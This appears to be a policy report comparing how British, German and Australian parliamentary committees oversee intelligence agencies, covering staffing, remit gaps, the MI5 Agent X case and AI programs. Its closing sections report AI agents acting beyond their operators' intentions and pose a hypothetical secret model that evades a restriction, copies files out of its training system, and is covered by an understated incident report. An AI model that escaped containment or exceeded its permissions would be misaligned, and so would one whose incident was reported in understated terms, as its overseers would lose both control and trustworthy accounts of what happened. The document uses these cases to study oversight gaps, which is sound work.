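| Staff in the three bodies | About 650 | About 1,580 | About 1,580 |
| ISC posts | 15.1 | 9 | 30.1 |
| Staff overseen per ISC post | About 43 | About 175 | About 52 |

By this measure, each post covered four times as many people in 2024/25 as in 2013. Even with the extra posts, each would cover slightly more people than when the committee started. The committee would need about 37 posts to return to the 2013 ratio.

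The true ratios are much higher, because the three bodies counted are among the smaller ones. MI5 alone had about 5,400 staff in March 2023, and including them would raise the 2024/25 ratio from 175 to roughly 770.

Spending from the Single Intelligence Account, which funds MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, was £4.36 billion in 2022/23. The committee's budget that year was about 37 pence for every £1,000 of this spending. The account leaves out some of the bodies the committee oversees, including Defence Intelligence, so the committee's budget was an even smaller share of total spending by the bodies it oversees.

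The committee also says that the organisations it oversees now spend £3 billion a year more than in 2014. It does not break the increase down by organisation or say whether it has adjusted for inflation, so the figure doesn't show how much any one agency's spending has grown in real terms.

These ratios don't measure how many staff the committee needs. An agency that doubles in size does not necessarily raise twice as many questions for parliament, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's staff and the National Audit Office also examine parts of the agencies' work. But the committee's job has clearly become larger and more technical since 2013, and nobody has given a reason why it should need fewer people.

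### What the government has agreed to

During the staffing crisis, the committee asked for a short-term increase of 15 posts on top of the original 15.1. Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, agreed shortly before the 2024 election, but officials did not act on his decision before Parliament was dissolved. The committee raised the request again in January 2025.

On 1 May 2025 Beamish made the dispute public, warning that the committee risked being unable to function, according to Civil Service World's *Security watchdogs take aim at Cabinet Office*. Twelve days later, officials confirmed the increase in writing. Talks were already under way, so the timing does not prove that publicity caused it, but private requests had achieved little over the previous year. By December the Intelligence and Security Committee had begun recruiting, as its *Press Notice* (2025) announced.

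The government says it has dealt with the shortage and is still working on independence. In February 2026 the minister Darren Jones told the Commons that the government had raised the staffing budget and was considering whether someone other than the Cabinet Office should employ the staff. He was replying to Lewis, the former chair, who had urged him to grant the independence the committee had wanted for years. Jones pointed out that the complaints in the annual report dated from before Labour took office. He also called the staff's work exemplary and the committee "strongly independent of Government".

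Being employed by the Cabinet Office did not stop staff from helping to produce the 2018 rendition report, which openly criticised the government for withholding witnesses. But a committee with independent-minded members and honest staff can still lack the people to start an inquiry. The department's control of the budget matters most for inquiries that never take place, and a published report is not evidence about those.

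The arrangement also exposes the staff to suspicion they may not deserve. During the dispute over the Mandelson papers, the Conservative peer Baroness Finn raised the subject of the ISC's staff in the House of Lords, and Beamish defended them as dedicated and hard-working. The committee was about to decide whether the government could withhold passages from the papers, and the civil servants helping it had the same employer that was handling the papers' release.

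The Mandelson papers have also added to the committee's workload. When Beamish asked whether the committee would get more resources for the task if it needed them, the Leader of the Lords, Baroness Smith of Basildon, replied that it was important for the resources to be available and that discussions were under way. In May another minister, Nick Thomas-Symonds, was asked whether the increase covered legal advice from outside the government. According to Parallel Parliament, he declined to comment on the committee's resourcing decisions. In November Little told Beamish that Cabinet Office officials would contact his secretariat about another round of documents.

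### The proposed independent office

The committee proposes a new office set up as a *body corporate*, a legal entity that can employ people and hold money in its own name. A new board would link the office to Parliament. The committee thinks this will probably require amending the Justice and Security Act 2013.

Britain already has a model for such an office. The National Audit Office, which audits government departments, is a body corporate whose staff are not civil servants, and a commission of MPs examines its budget. A department that receives a critical audit cannot respond by cutting the auditors' funding. A similar arrangement for the ISC would remove the conflict of interest without requiring Parliament to run a secure office.

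The new office's independence would depend largely on who appointed its board and set its budget, which the committee's published outline does not specify. If the Cabinet Office kept control of the money, it could still cut the number of staff, even though they would have a new employer. The new office would also need a secure building and computer systems, and buying these from the government could make it dependent in a new way.

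Progress has been slow. When asked in May 2025 whether the government would move the secretariat out of the Cabinet Office, a minister replied in June only that the government was "engaging constructively" with the committee (Parallel Parliament). In April 2026, Dan Jarvis said that officials were working with the committee to find "the best operating model for the future" (Parallel Parliament). He confirmed that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the increase in money and staff that the committee requested, but he gave no date for an independent office, so the department could still withdraw those resources.

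### Who employs the staff in Berlin and Canberra?

The German panel's staff belong to the Bundestag's administration, and the Bundestag pays for them from its own section of the federal budget. The Permanent Commissioner, who investigates on the panel's behalf, also runs its secretariat. The Chancellery cannot dismiss him or cut his office's budget by itself, even if he is investigating the BND. The governing parties still have some control, because they have a majority in the Bundestag and on the panel. The Bundestag votes on the budget, and the panel gives the Commissioner his assignments.

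German members may also get help from employees of their own parliamentary group. The Control Panel Act lets these aides read files if they have security clearance and the panel agrees after hearing from the government. An aide could be useful to an opposition member such as Konstantin von Notz, but he needs support from the governing parties to get one approved, just as he does to give the Commissioner an assignment.

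In Australia the PJCIS secretariat is employed by the Department of the House of Representatives, a parliamentary department separate from the ministries and agencies that the committee oversees. Parliament votes the department's funding, and the department divides it among the committees it serves. The PJCIS therefore has less reason than the ISC to fear retaliation from an agency, though it must compete with other committees for staff.

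| | Britain | Germany | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Cabinet Office | Bundestag administration | Department of the House of Representatives |
| Source of the budget | Cabinet Office allocation | Bundestag's section of the federal budget | Parliamentary department's budget |
| Posts | 9 in 2024/25; 30.1 with the agreed increase | Not confirmed for 2026 | Not confirmed for 2026 |
| Help for individual members | Shared committee staff | Shared staff, plus approved aides from parliamentary groups | Shared staff; the 2025 reform left out cleared aides for the chair and deputy |

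Germany and Australia clearly protect their committees' staff from the executive better than Britain does. Without current headcounts, it is harder to judge whether they also provide enough staff. Even those figures would not be directly comparable, because the German office investigates operations, while the Australian secretariat spends much of its time on bills and leaves operations to the inspector-general, who has a separate staff.

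### Can the committees hire technical experts?

Some secret programs are difficult to understand even with access to every document. A lawyer can check whether a minister signed a warrant, but may not be able to tell whether a database deletes records when it is supposed to. The Intelligence and Security Committee says that technological change requires different expertise, and that it could not bring in subject specialists within its existing headcount. It wants to offer more competitive terms to recruit from a wider range of people.

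Its inquiry into cloud computing shows the risk of delay. The committee began the inquiry in May 2021 and was still receiving written evidence in the two years to March 2025. Meanwhile, MI5 was building its own cloud platform and moving data onto it. The committee's advice may come too late to affect the platform's basic design. Elections and general understaffing also slowed the committee, so the lack of specialists may not have been the main cause of the delay.

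Outside experts can help a committee by giving evidence. In the ISC's China inquiry, the government called its response to the Chinese threat "robust", while external experts told the committee that there was no strategy at all. Their evidence was useful because they could judge much of China policy from public information. An engineer who has not seen a secret computer system can tell a committee how such systems usually fail, but not whether that particular system has failed.

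Germany has a more direct method. Its Control Panel can commission an expert to investigate, which provides specialist help without a permanent post. But this requires a two-thirds majority, so it is unsuitable for routine questions. It would be simpler to employ a few engineers in the secretariat, who could work on successive investigations and learn how the services' systems fit together.

Anyone who reads the files also needs security clearance, and the organisations the committees oversee often help grant it. In Germany the BfV helps carry out the checks. Australian law requires the PJCIS's staff to be cleared to the same level as ASIS officers, and in 2023 parliament gave ASIO responsibility for the country's highest clearances. Britain's vetting agency moved into the Cabinet Office in 2020.

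Using the same vetting system for everyone who handles the same secrets makes sense for good reasons, but it gives former intelligence officers an advantage in recruitment because they are more likely to have held a clearance and already know the systems. They may also be reluctant to criticise former colleagues. A university engineer without those ties could wait months for clearance, and a short inquiry might be over by then.

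## Does having one committee help, or does it leave gaps?

A second intelligence committee in Britain would face the same ministerial vetoes as the ISC, and the Cabinet Office could leave it just as short of staff. Many of the ISC's weaknesses would therefore remain if Britain added another committee. Others clearly result from having only one, and a parliament deciding how many committees to create needs to distinguish between the two kinds.

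The usual argument for a single committee is that it makes secrets easier to protect, lets members build expertise, and gives agencies and whistleblowers one place to go. The risk is that nobody else will notice what it misses. Critics also fear that its members will grow too close to the agencies, and that governments will turn other committees away because a specialised one exists.

### Secrets, expertise and a known address

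Lewis claims that the ISC has a clean record on leaks, which is the best evidence for keeping a committee small. Germany's panel is about the same size but has had trouble with leaks, so size evidently isn't the only thing that matters.

Keeping secrets has not reliably given the ISC access to evidence. By 2017 it had kept them for more than two decades, but the government still refused it the submission on Reyaad Khan and most of the witnesses it wanted for its rendition inquiry. Germany's panel can demand original files despite the leaks because the law entitles it to them.

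The ISC's reputation helped in February 2026, when, according to the Institute for Government, the government agreed to a compromise that made the committee the referee over the Mandelson papers. Agreeing on a referee would have been harder if several committees had competed for the job.

The claim about expertise also has some support. Four of the nine members appointed in December 2024, including the new chair, Lord Beamish, had sat on the previous committee. Experience helped the committee negotiate over the triple lock, because members remembered which earlier promises ministers had broken.

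However, a single committee has limited time. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees seven organisations. In the two years to March 2025, it held 35 full meetings and made one visit to those organisations, while also covering two major bills and several inquiries. For more than six months of that period, there was no committee. Australia's committee has a similar workload problem. Germany has put much of its oversight expertise in a full-time Commissioner, who could serve two committees as easily as one.

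Agencies seem to value having one committee to deal with. Their heads often tell the ISC that its scrutiny provides their "licence to operate". Whistleblowers have shown less interest, even in Germany, where the Control Panel heard from only three members of staff in seventeen months.

### Do members come to think like the agencies?

Some of the ISC's positions suggest that they do. For years the committee has called for reform of the Official Secrets Act 1989. In its latest annual report it complained that prosecutors must prove damage for certain unauthorised disclosures, and that the maximum sentence of two years is too short. There is a reasonable case for changing both, but the changes would also increase the risk for an officer who reveals wrongdoing. One might have expected a committee that depends on such people for information to ask first for better protection for them.

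The committee has also criticised the agencies harshly, most obviously in its 2018 rendition report. In its China inquiry, it found that until recently the agencies had not recognised that countering Chinese interference in Britain was partly their job.

Adding committees would not necessarily stop overseers from becoming too close to the agencies, because every committee that reads secrets depends on the agencies to supply them. Parliament also needs people outside these committees. Andrew Tyrie and his all-party group investigated rendition for two decades without the ISC's access, and could speak publicly about whatever they found.

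### Security work that no committee fully examines

Britain's most serious gap opened because the ISC's remit did not change when security work moved to other departments. In 2018 the government adopted the "Fusion Doctrine", under which departments of all kinds were to use their powers for national security. Security tasks then spread to teams in departments that had rarely handled them, such as the Department for Business and Trade and the Department for Education. The MOU lists none of these teams.

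One example is the Investment Security Unit. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or reverse takeovers that threaten national security, and the unit advises them with help from the intelligence agencies. In November 2022, ministers ordered the Chinese-owned company Nexperia to sell at least 86% of a chip factory in Newport, Wales.

The unit began in the business department, so the Commons committee for that department scrutinised it. It has since moved to the National Security Secretariat, one of the Cabinet Office bodies that the ISC oversees. The Business and Trade Committee is still responsible for scrutinising it, but has no routine access to classified information. The ISC has secure computers, secure storage and vetted staff, which ordinary select committees lack. It complains that nobody has adequately explained how the Business and Trade Committee is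 supposed to scrutinise the unit without them.

In a case like Newport, the business committee can ask ministers about jobs, trade and the published order, but can't routinely read what the agencies told the unit about the buyer. The ISC can ask MI5 for its assessment of the buyer, but has no recognised role in examining how the unit used it. So neither committee can properly judge whether the intelligence justified the decision. The owner can challenge an order in court, but nobody is likely to sue over a dangerous takeover that ministers allowed.

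Another committee, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, takes a broader view. It has 22 members from both Houses and can require documents, but it too lacks the ISC's regular access to secrets. In March 2026 it reported "a distinct lack of clarity" over which departments are responsible for which parts of national security, which makes it difficult to list what the ISC is missing. One MP, Derek Twigg, sits on both committees, but he is not allowed to tell the Joint Committee what he learns on the ISC.

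Britain's ISC misses investment units because its remit depends on a list, but a single committee can have a broader remit. Canada's 2017 Act lets its committee review any department's activity that relates to national security or intelligence, although a minister can stop it from reviewing an operation in progress. A Canadian investment unit would therefore fall within the committee's remit from the day the unit was created. Having only one committee with access to secrets does make the British gap more serious, since no other committee can fill it.

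Germany also defines its panel's remit by naming the organisations it oversees, so the panel could not follow the Anis Amri case into the police and immigration offices. But in 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in favour of Konstantin Kuhle, a member of the Bundestag, that the government cannot use the panel's existence as a reason to refuse to answer other members' questions. British select committees have no comparable ruling.

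### Five years of asking for a new list

Extending the ISC's remit does not have to take long. In April 2020 the Foreign and Defence Secretaries added the National Cyber Force to it by letter. That was an easy case, because the force draws on GCHQ and the defence ministry, whose intelligence work the committee already oversaw.

The committee first asked for a broader update on 20 May 2021 and sent specific proposals two weeks later. It repeated them in its annual reports of December 2021 and December 2022. In March 2023 the Home Office minister Lord Sharpe told the Lords that it would be wrong to make the Prime Minister act "so soon" after the committee's proposal. Lord West (2023) pointed out in *National Security Bill*, a letter on the committee's behalf, that the request was by then 21 months old. In June Sharpe said that the existing MOU was sufficient, although nobody had told the committee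 that the Prime Minister had finished considering the matter.

The government also told the committee that it was not bound by assurances an earlier government had given Parliament. This may be correct, since ministers can't normally bind their successors with a speech. But Parliament heard the assurance about the committee's remit while deciding whether to leave the details to an MOU, and it might have insisted on a stricter law if it had known that later governments could disregard the assurance.

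Peers then tried to use the National Security Bill to require an update to the MOU, because the government had not agreed to one. Tom Tugendhat, the security minister, argued in the Commons that the government and the committee could already revise the MOU by agreement and that legislation was the wrong way to change it, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *National Security Bill Debate* (2023). Ministers offered a weaker version, which became section 93 of the National Security Act 2023. It requires the government and the committee to begin considering whether to change the MOU within six months of the relevant part of the Act coming into force, but sets no date for finishing.

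That part came into force in December 2023. The Deputy National Security Adviser wrote to the committee about it the following May. The government dates the letter 23 May, while the committee dates it 28 May and says it arrived two days before Parliament was dissolved. A year later, each side seemed to be waiting for the other. The committee wrote that it had received no update, while a minister, according to Parallel Parliament, told Parliament that the government would consider any response the committee sent.

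Keir Starmer met the Intelligence and Security Committee in July 2025 and promised to work with it on its remit, according to the committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025). By April 2026 this promise had led to a Cabinet Office review of the committee's memorandum of understanding. Parallel Parliament's record of the review gives no completion date.

In June a former member of the committee told the Commons that parts of government were still outside its oversight, and called for a power to summon witnesses. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, replied that the legal framework was "sufficiently robust", according to Westminster Brief's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026). She cited the surveillance warrants that she and a judge must both approve. Those warrants are a safeguard, but they don't help anyone examine the Investment Security Unit's advice on a takeover.

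The committee now argues that its remit already covers all of the government's intelligence and security work, and that the MOU's list is only illustrative. This is hard to reconcile with section 2 of the 2013 Act, which refers to activities set out in the MOU. The committee would be stronger if new security teams came under its oversight automatically unless it and the government agreed to leave them out. At present, the old list stays in force until they agree to change it, so the government loses nothing by delaying.

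### Who else is watching?

The ISC and the German panel both work alongside several other bodies. In its annual report, the ISC acknowledged that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office and the National Audit Office also see classified material regularly. Its press notice on the report called the ISC the only body that can scrutinise the British intelligence community, which is accurate if it means the only committee of Parliament.

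| Country | Body | What it examines | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Use of surveillance, hacking and informants by more than 600 public bodies | Inspect files; judges on his staff must approve the most intrusive warrants |
| Britain | Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Complaints about surveillance and the agencies' conduct | Rule as a court and award compensation |
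| Britain | National Audit Office | Accounts and value for money | Audit secret spending |
| Britain | Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy | The government's overall strategy | Require documents and question witnesses, without routine access to secrets |
| Germany | Trust panel of Budget Committee members | The services' secret budgets | Approve or change spending plans |
| Germany | G10 Commission | Interception of particular people's communications | Stop an interception; the 2026 reform gives its work to the Independent Control Council |
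| Germany | Independent Control Council | The BND's foreign surveillance | Review surveillance orders before they take effect |
| Germany | Bundestag committees of inquiry | A single affair | Summon witnesses and question them in public |

In Germany, members of parliament sit on several of the bodies that see secrets. In Britain, the ISC is the only group of politicians outside the government with regular access, and the other bodies with access consist mostly of judges, inspectors and auditors. They can establish whether MI5 broke the law or wasted money, but it isn't their job to judge whether a lawful operation was politically wise. If the ISC can't examine that question, probably nobody outside the government will.

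### What an expert overseer found at MI5

A recent MI5 case shows how much an expert overseer can find and how several overseers can fail together. "Agent X" was a neo-Nazi informant who used his role with MI5 to terrorise his girlfriend, known publicly as "Beth". When the BBC prepared to report on him, MI5 falsely told the courts that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying that anyone is an informant. An MI5 officer had confirmed X's role to a BBC reporter while trying to persuade him to drop the story.

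The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors examined the case in August 2022. They found poor record-keeping and failures to protect both the agent and people affected by what he did. They also concluded from the files that MI5 had told the BBC about X's role. The statement by IPCO (2025) describes what happened to that conclusion:

1. In February 2023 the inspectors sent MI5 a draft of their report so that it could check the facts. MI5 firmly denied having disclosed X's role.
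2. The inspectors asked for records from the time, first at a meeting in April and then in a letter from the commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, in December.
3. MI5 had no such records. It sent copies of the evidence it had prepared for the High Court.
4. Leveson's office removed the finding, partly because the BBC reporter's own court statement had not mentioned the disclosure. It kept its criticism of the missing records.

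Extra overseers offer little protection if they all get their facts from the same agency. MI5 had supported one false statement with another. The commissioner gave the evidence weight because MI5 had put it before a court, but the court had also relied on MI5. Something similar happened when MI5 used the ISC's 2005 report to deny knowing about ill-treatment.

A journalist exposed MI5's false evidence in February 2025, when the BBC produced notes and recordings of the reporter's phone calls with MI5, according to the BBC's *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence*. Two investigations, one internal and one by an outside lawyer, Sir Jonathan Jones, then blamed a series of mistakes and found no deliberate attempt to mislead the court. The High Court was not satisfied with them. It found that MI5 had misled the court, the tribunal, the commissioner and the special advocates, who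 are the lawyers allowed to see secret evidence. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Attorney General v BBC and Beth v Investigatory Powers Tribunal press summary* (2025) stressed that all these safeguards depend on the agencies' candour.

In September 2025 the Prime Minister directed the commissioner to investigate, and Leveson's deputy, Sir John Goldring, led the work. His report appeared on 16 July 2026. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), Goldring found that the officer who had spoken to the BBC knew throughout what he had done and failed to report it, and that others in MI5 also knew. He also found that the agent's file contained evidence that should have prompted questions, and that MI5's lawyers had not explained the duty of candour to the staff who supplied information for MI5's witness statements.

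This investigation went much further than the earlier ones. The ISC would have struggled to do the same work because it has limited access to particular operations. But the expert overseer also needed help. Mahmood noted in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026) that the investigation, which the courts had wanted, fell outside the commissioner's usual work. It probably would not have happened without the BBC's recordings.

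Mahmood promised to hold MI5's director general more closely to account, bring in more independent challenge at senior level and scrutinise how the service handles litigation. The measures she listed are sensible, but none gives the ISC or the commissioner a new power to check what MI5 tells them.

### What can three countries prove?

Comparing Britain, Germany and Australia can't show the effect of having one main committee, because all three have one. For the same reason, having one can't explain why their committees differ so much in what they may see, from original files on current operations in Germany to almost nothing about operations in Australia. The wording of each statute is a much better explanation.

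Comparative research has the same limitation. *From committees of parliamentarians to parliamentary committees* (2020), by Andrew Defty of the University of Lincoln, compares reforms in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The title refers to the difference between a body of politicians that belongs to the government and a committee that belongs to parliament, which helps explain what changed in Britain in 2013. All four countries had given intelligence oversight to one main committee, so the comparison is more useful for judging how to design such a committee than whether to add a second.

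Cases in which two bodies examined the same affair are better evidence. German committees of inquiry went further than the Control Panel on both the American search terms and Anis Amri, and British court proceedings exposed gaps in the ISC's 2007 rendition report. These cases support having a second investigative body, particularly one with different powers. A second committee that had the ISC's powers and relied on the same agency searches could easily have missed the same documents.

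All three countries also have parliamentary systems, in which the government usually depends on a majority in the lower house. Its supporters often have a majority on the oversight committee too, so some of the apparent weakness of a single committee may come from members' reluctance to embarrass their own side. This explanation seems especially plausible for the German panel, where five of the six members come from governing parties. But parliamentary systems can protect the opposition. In Germany, for example, a quarter of the Bundestag's members can force it to set up a committee of inquiry.

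### Would the lessons hold in the United States?

American legislators are in a different position because the president does not depend on their support to stay in office. The president's party may control only one chamber of Congress, or neither. Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas, and Congress can refuse to fund a program.

Divided government gives committees a motive to use these powers. In 1975, when Gerald Ford, a Republican, was president, the Democratic Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. The committee exposed assassination plots and the secret opening of Americans' mail. In 2019, the acting head of US intelligence withheld from Congress a whistleblower's complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The Democratic-led House intelligence committee subpoenaed the complaint, and the administration handed it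 over within two weeks.

Party conflict is only part of the explanation. From 2009 to 2014, when Democrats held both the Senate and the White House, the Senate intelligence committee investigated the CIA's torture of prisoners. It published a long summary despite months of argument with the CIA and the administration over redactions. The torture had taken place under a Republican president, which made the inquiry politically easier, but the committee still needed its own staff and access to millions of pages of CIA records.

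Sharing the work among several committees has also drawn criticism in the United States. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It recommended either one joint committee or a single committee in each chamber that controlled both policy and money, but Congress adopted neither model. The commission also found that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees.

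Having several committees does not guarantee that more people learn the most sensitive secrets either. American law lets the president limit notice of some covert actions to eight congressional leaders. The government at first similarly restricted briefings on the warrantless surveillance program it began after 2001. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate the program because he was not allowed to consult staff or lawyers.

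The British lesson about remit should apply easily to a presidential system. A remit defined by a list of named offices will go out of date in Washington as it has in London, whichever party has the majority. The problem of candour should carry over too, since an agency can mislead either a hostile or a friendly committee.

If Britain had a second committee, the government would probably have a large say in who sat on it, as it does with the ISC. In the United States, voters elect each chamber separately, so two committees give the opposition two chances to control an investigation. In 2019, when each party controlled one chamber, a joint committee with equal numbers from each party might not have agreed to issue the subpoena for the Ukraine complaint.

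## How would the three committees cope with a secret AI program?

The three committees have told the public little about how their own countries' intelligence services use AI. In its latest annual report, Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee discussed AI mainly as a threat from others. It reported the agencies' assessment that hostile states and criminals already use AI to launch more cyber attacks and make them more damaging. The committee listed two inquiries under way, on Iran and cloud computing, but none on the British agencies' own AI.

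A peer recalled in a Lords debate, published by Westminster Brief, that MI5's director general had warned of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The German service chiefs also raised the subject at their October hearing. Germany's oversight panel may have asked its Permanent Commissioner to investigate such systems, but its latest activity report does not list the topics of his investigations. Australia's committee can use its yearly reviews, held mostly in private, to ask what the agencies spend on AI.

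Some expert overseers have technical help. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gave the Investigatory Powers Commissioner a Technology Advisory Panel, which advises on how new technology affects surveillance. Germany's Independent Control Council may have less help, since it lacks technical specialists, according to Görlitz.

British select committees have moved faster, and in public. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (formerly the Business and Trade Committee), describes a single day of evidence on 13 October. The committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then four AI companies, then the government's AI Security Institute. Five weeks later it published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of a legal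 power to examine models and the lack of compulsory incident reporting. But the committee has no routine access to secrets, so it cannot properly examine what MI5 or GCHQ does with AI.

### Fifty-six months on cloud computing

The ISC has come closest to examining the agencies' AI in its inquiry into cloud computing, the renting of storage and processing power from another organisation's data centres. Cloud companies also supply AI tools. In 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 had signed a contract with Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to ITPro's *UK spy agencies supercharge espionage efforts with AWS data deal*, the agencies wanted its data analysis and AI tools, including rapid translation of audio recordings. The Ministry of Defence would also use the service during joint operations.

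The contract raised questions that a secret AI program would raise again. *UK Intelligence Agencies and the Commercial Cloud*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, pointed to concerns about giving such work to companies based abroad and about how to oversee it.

The ISC had begun its inquiry in May 2021, before the contract became public. It reported that it had "progressed" the work between August 2022 and March 2023 (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2023). It received more written evidence over the next two years, and in October 2025 its website still listed the inquiry as current. Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, received the report on 5 January 2026, 56 months after the inquiry began.

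The report was closed, meaning secret. Starmer's announcement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, was three sentences long and mentioned no findings. Voters therefore do not know whether the committee thought the Amazon contract was safe or made any recommendations about AI. The government sent a closed response on 6 March, 60 days after receiving the report, the target in the MOU.

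The committee's annual report gives no specific reason for the delay. The 2024 election and the staff shortage must have contributed, and members were also working on China, Iran, international partnerships and two large bills. The agencies were still moving to the cloud while the committee studied the move, so the evidence kept changing.

ChatGPT did not exist when the inquiry started. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer who sits in the Lords, equated twelve months with three generations of frontier AI models, the most capable available at a given time. By his measure, the inquiry lasted fourteen generations. Some findings would still hold after such a wait, such as those on who may enter a data centre or what happens if a foreign supplier withdraws, but findings about what a particular model can do would be out of date.

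### Does the ISC oversee the AI Security Institute?

Under the current rules it almost certainly does not. The AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham's new government decided in 2026 to disband.

The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, is addressed to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, at both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Moving the institute to the business department would not bring it within the ISC's remit. Moving it to the Cabinet Office would do so only if ministers put it inside one of the two units there that the ISC oversees. Otherwise, the government and the ISC would have to add the institute to the MOU to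 bring it within the remit.

The institute nevertheless does security work. Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that the institute works with the national security community. It has also published guidance on cyber defence with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The ISC can therefore ask GCHQ what the centre learned from a test, but cannot require the institute to explain how it ran the test. The same split already hampers scrutiny of the Investment Security Unit.

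Under its own, broader reading of its remit, the ISC could already ask the institute for secret test results, but the institute would have no clear duty to reply.

The institute's own conduct also needs oversight. In September 2026, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the Commons that several AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human involvement) had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had reported such incidents. A select committee can publicly question the institute about an incident, but if the details were classified, no committee of Parliament would have a clear right to them.

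### A hypothetical program

In a hypothetical case, a defence ministry pays a private laboratory to train a frontier model in secret. An ally contributes intercepted messages and its analysts' reports to the training data. An intelligence agency will use the finished model to decide which people and networks deserve closer attention.

During a test, the model gets around a restriction and copies files out of the closed system where the laboratory is training it. The laboratory sends the ministry an incident report. One of its engineers thinks the report plays down what happened.

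The agency is GCHQ in Britain, the BND in Germany and the Australian Signals Directorate in Australia. An ally could plausibly be involved, since MPs have already used a UK Parliament report to urge closer partnership on defence AI between Australian, British and American industry.

All three committees oversee the agency that will use the model, though without a referral Australia's can review only the agency's administration and spending. The defence ministry's role is harder to examine. Britain's ISC could examine it if Defence Intelligence ran the contract, but probably not if the ministry's procurement or research staff did. Germany's panel could argue that a model for the BND is part of that service's work, whoever pays for it, and the ministry could reply that buying software from its own budget is not. Australia's PJCIS covers the defence intelligence agencies but not the rest of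 the ministry. Australia's new joint committee on defence might fill that gap, depending on how the two committees divide their work.

If the defence budget paid for the program, oversight would suffer especially in Germany. The trust panel might never see the cost, so the Permanent Commissioner would lose one of his best chances of noticing the program.

None of the three committees oversees the laboratory itself. The ISC could invite the laboratory's managers but not compel them to attend. The German panel can demand papers in official custody, which would include the laboratory's reports to the ministry but not its internal messages. The PJCIS has the strongest power of the three because it can summon private witnesses. It could ask what the laboratory charged, but could not make a witness reveal operationally sensitive information.

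In Britain, the ISC's ability to investigate a secret AI program would depend a great deal on whether the government calls it an operation, because the Prime Minister can block an inquiry into an operation. Training a model looks more like a procurement project. The ISC's annual report supports that view. It describes MI5's cloud platform as a major project and discusses its financing and compliance, and it treats an MI6 program to improve the service's data and "technical operational capabilities" the same way.

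The distinction would become harder to maintain once GCHQ started using the model. If the agency kept retraining it on new intercepts, training and use would be one continuous activity. A minister could then call the whole program an ongoing operation, much as David Cameron did with the campaign against Reyaad Khan's network. The ISC could reply that it was asking about the system, not about any target. Neither the Act nor the MOU settles who would be right.

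Whether a secret AI program counts as an operation makes little difference in Germany, whose panel can ask about current operations. In Australia it could prevent the PJCIS from reviewing the program, because the committee may review neither operations nor operational methods. A model that selects targets is probably an operational method, even if training it is not an operation.

In Britain a Secretary of State could withhold both the test results and the incident report on national-security grounds. The German government would find it harder to refuse, because test results do not identify an informant and contain few private details unless the model has repeated some from its training data. Ministers could claim protection for their deliberations while deciding whether to deploy the model, but that claim would weaken after the decision.

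Germany's government would also have to report the incident without being asked if it was an event of particular importance. But the ministry would have to recognise that importance from a report that the engineer thinks understates it. In Australia the agency could refuse to give operationally sensitive details, and a minister could issue a certificate to stop other witnesses from giving them.

**The ally's data.** An objection from the ally would matter least in Britain, where a minister could still show the ally's data to the ISC. In Germany and Australia, the objection could keep the data from the committees.

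AI adds a difficulty that these rules were not written to handle. Training combines the ally's messages with everything else the model learns from into billions of numerical settings, called weights. It is unclear whether the weights still contain the ally's information. If they do, the ally could in effect veto scrutiny of the entire model, but if they do not, the committee might receive test records in which the model repeats the ally's secrets word for word. A contract could settle the matter in advance by giving the committee access to test results whatever their origin, provided the officials drafting it consider the committee's need for access.

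British law treats the engineer, as a contractor's employee, somewhat more leniently than an intelligence officer. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, prosecutors must usually prove that his disclosure was damaging, unless the government has formally placed him under the stricter rule for officers. But he would face the same doubt about whether an uninvited letter to the committee counts as protected evidence.

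Germany protects employees of the three services who approach the panel, but not employees of a private laboratory. In Australia the engineer would be safest going to the inspector-general. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013 protects contractors' staff as well as officials. The PJCIS could not take up his complaint, but if it had learned of the program some other way, it could ask the inspector-general to inquire.

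In the table, "unclear" marks points on which the rules allow more than one reasonable answer.

| Question | Britain | Germany | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the committee oversee the agency's part? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only administration and spending without a referral |
| Does it oversee the ministry's part? | Only if a body listed in the MOU runs the program | **Unclear**: depends on whether it counts as the BND's work | No; **unclear** whether the defence committee does |
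| Can it reach the laboratory? | By invitation only | Through papers in official custody | By summons, except for operationally sensitive information |
| Is training an ongoing operation? | **Unclear**: probably not before the agency uses the model | Makes little difference | **Unclear**: if so, the committee may never review it |
| Who can refuse test results and incident reports? | A Secretary of State | The responsible minister, on three grounds | The agency, for operationally sensitive information; a minister can also block evidence |
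| What if the ally objects? | A minister may still share its data | The duty to inform ends | The committee may not review its data |
| Do the weights count as the ally's data? | **Unclear** | **Unclear** | **Unclear** |
| Can the engineer approach the committee safely? | **Unclear** | No specific protection | **Unclear**; the inspector-general is safer |
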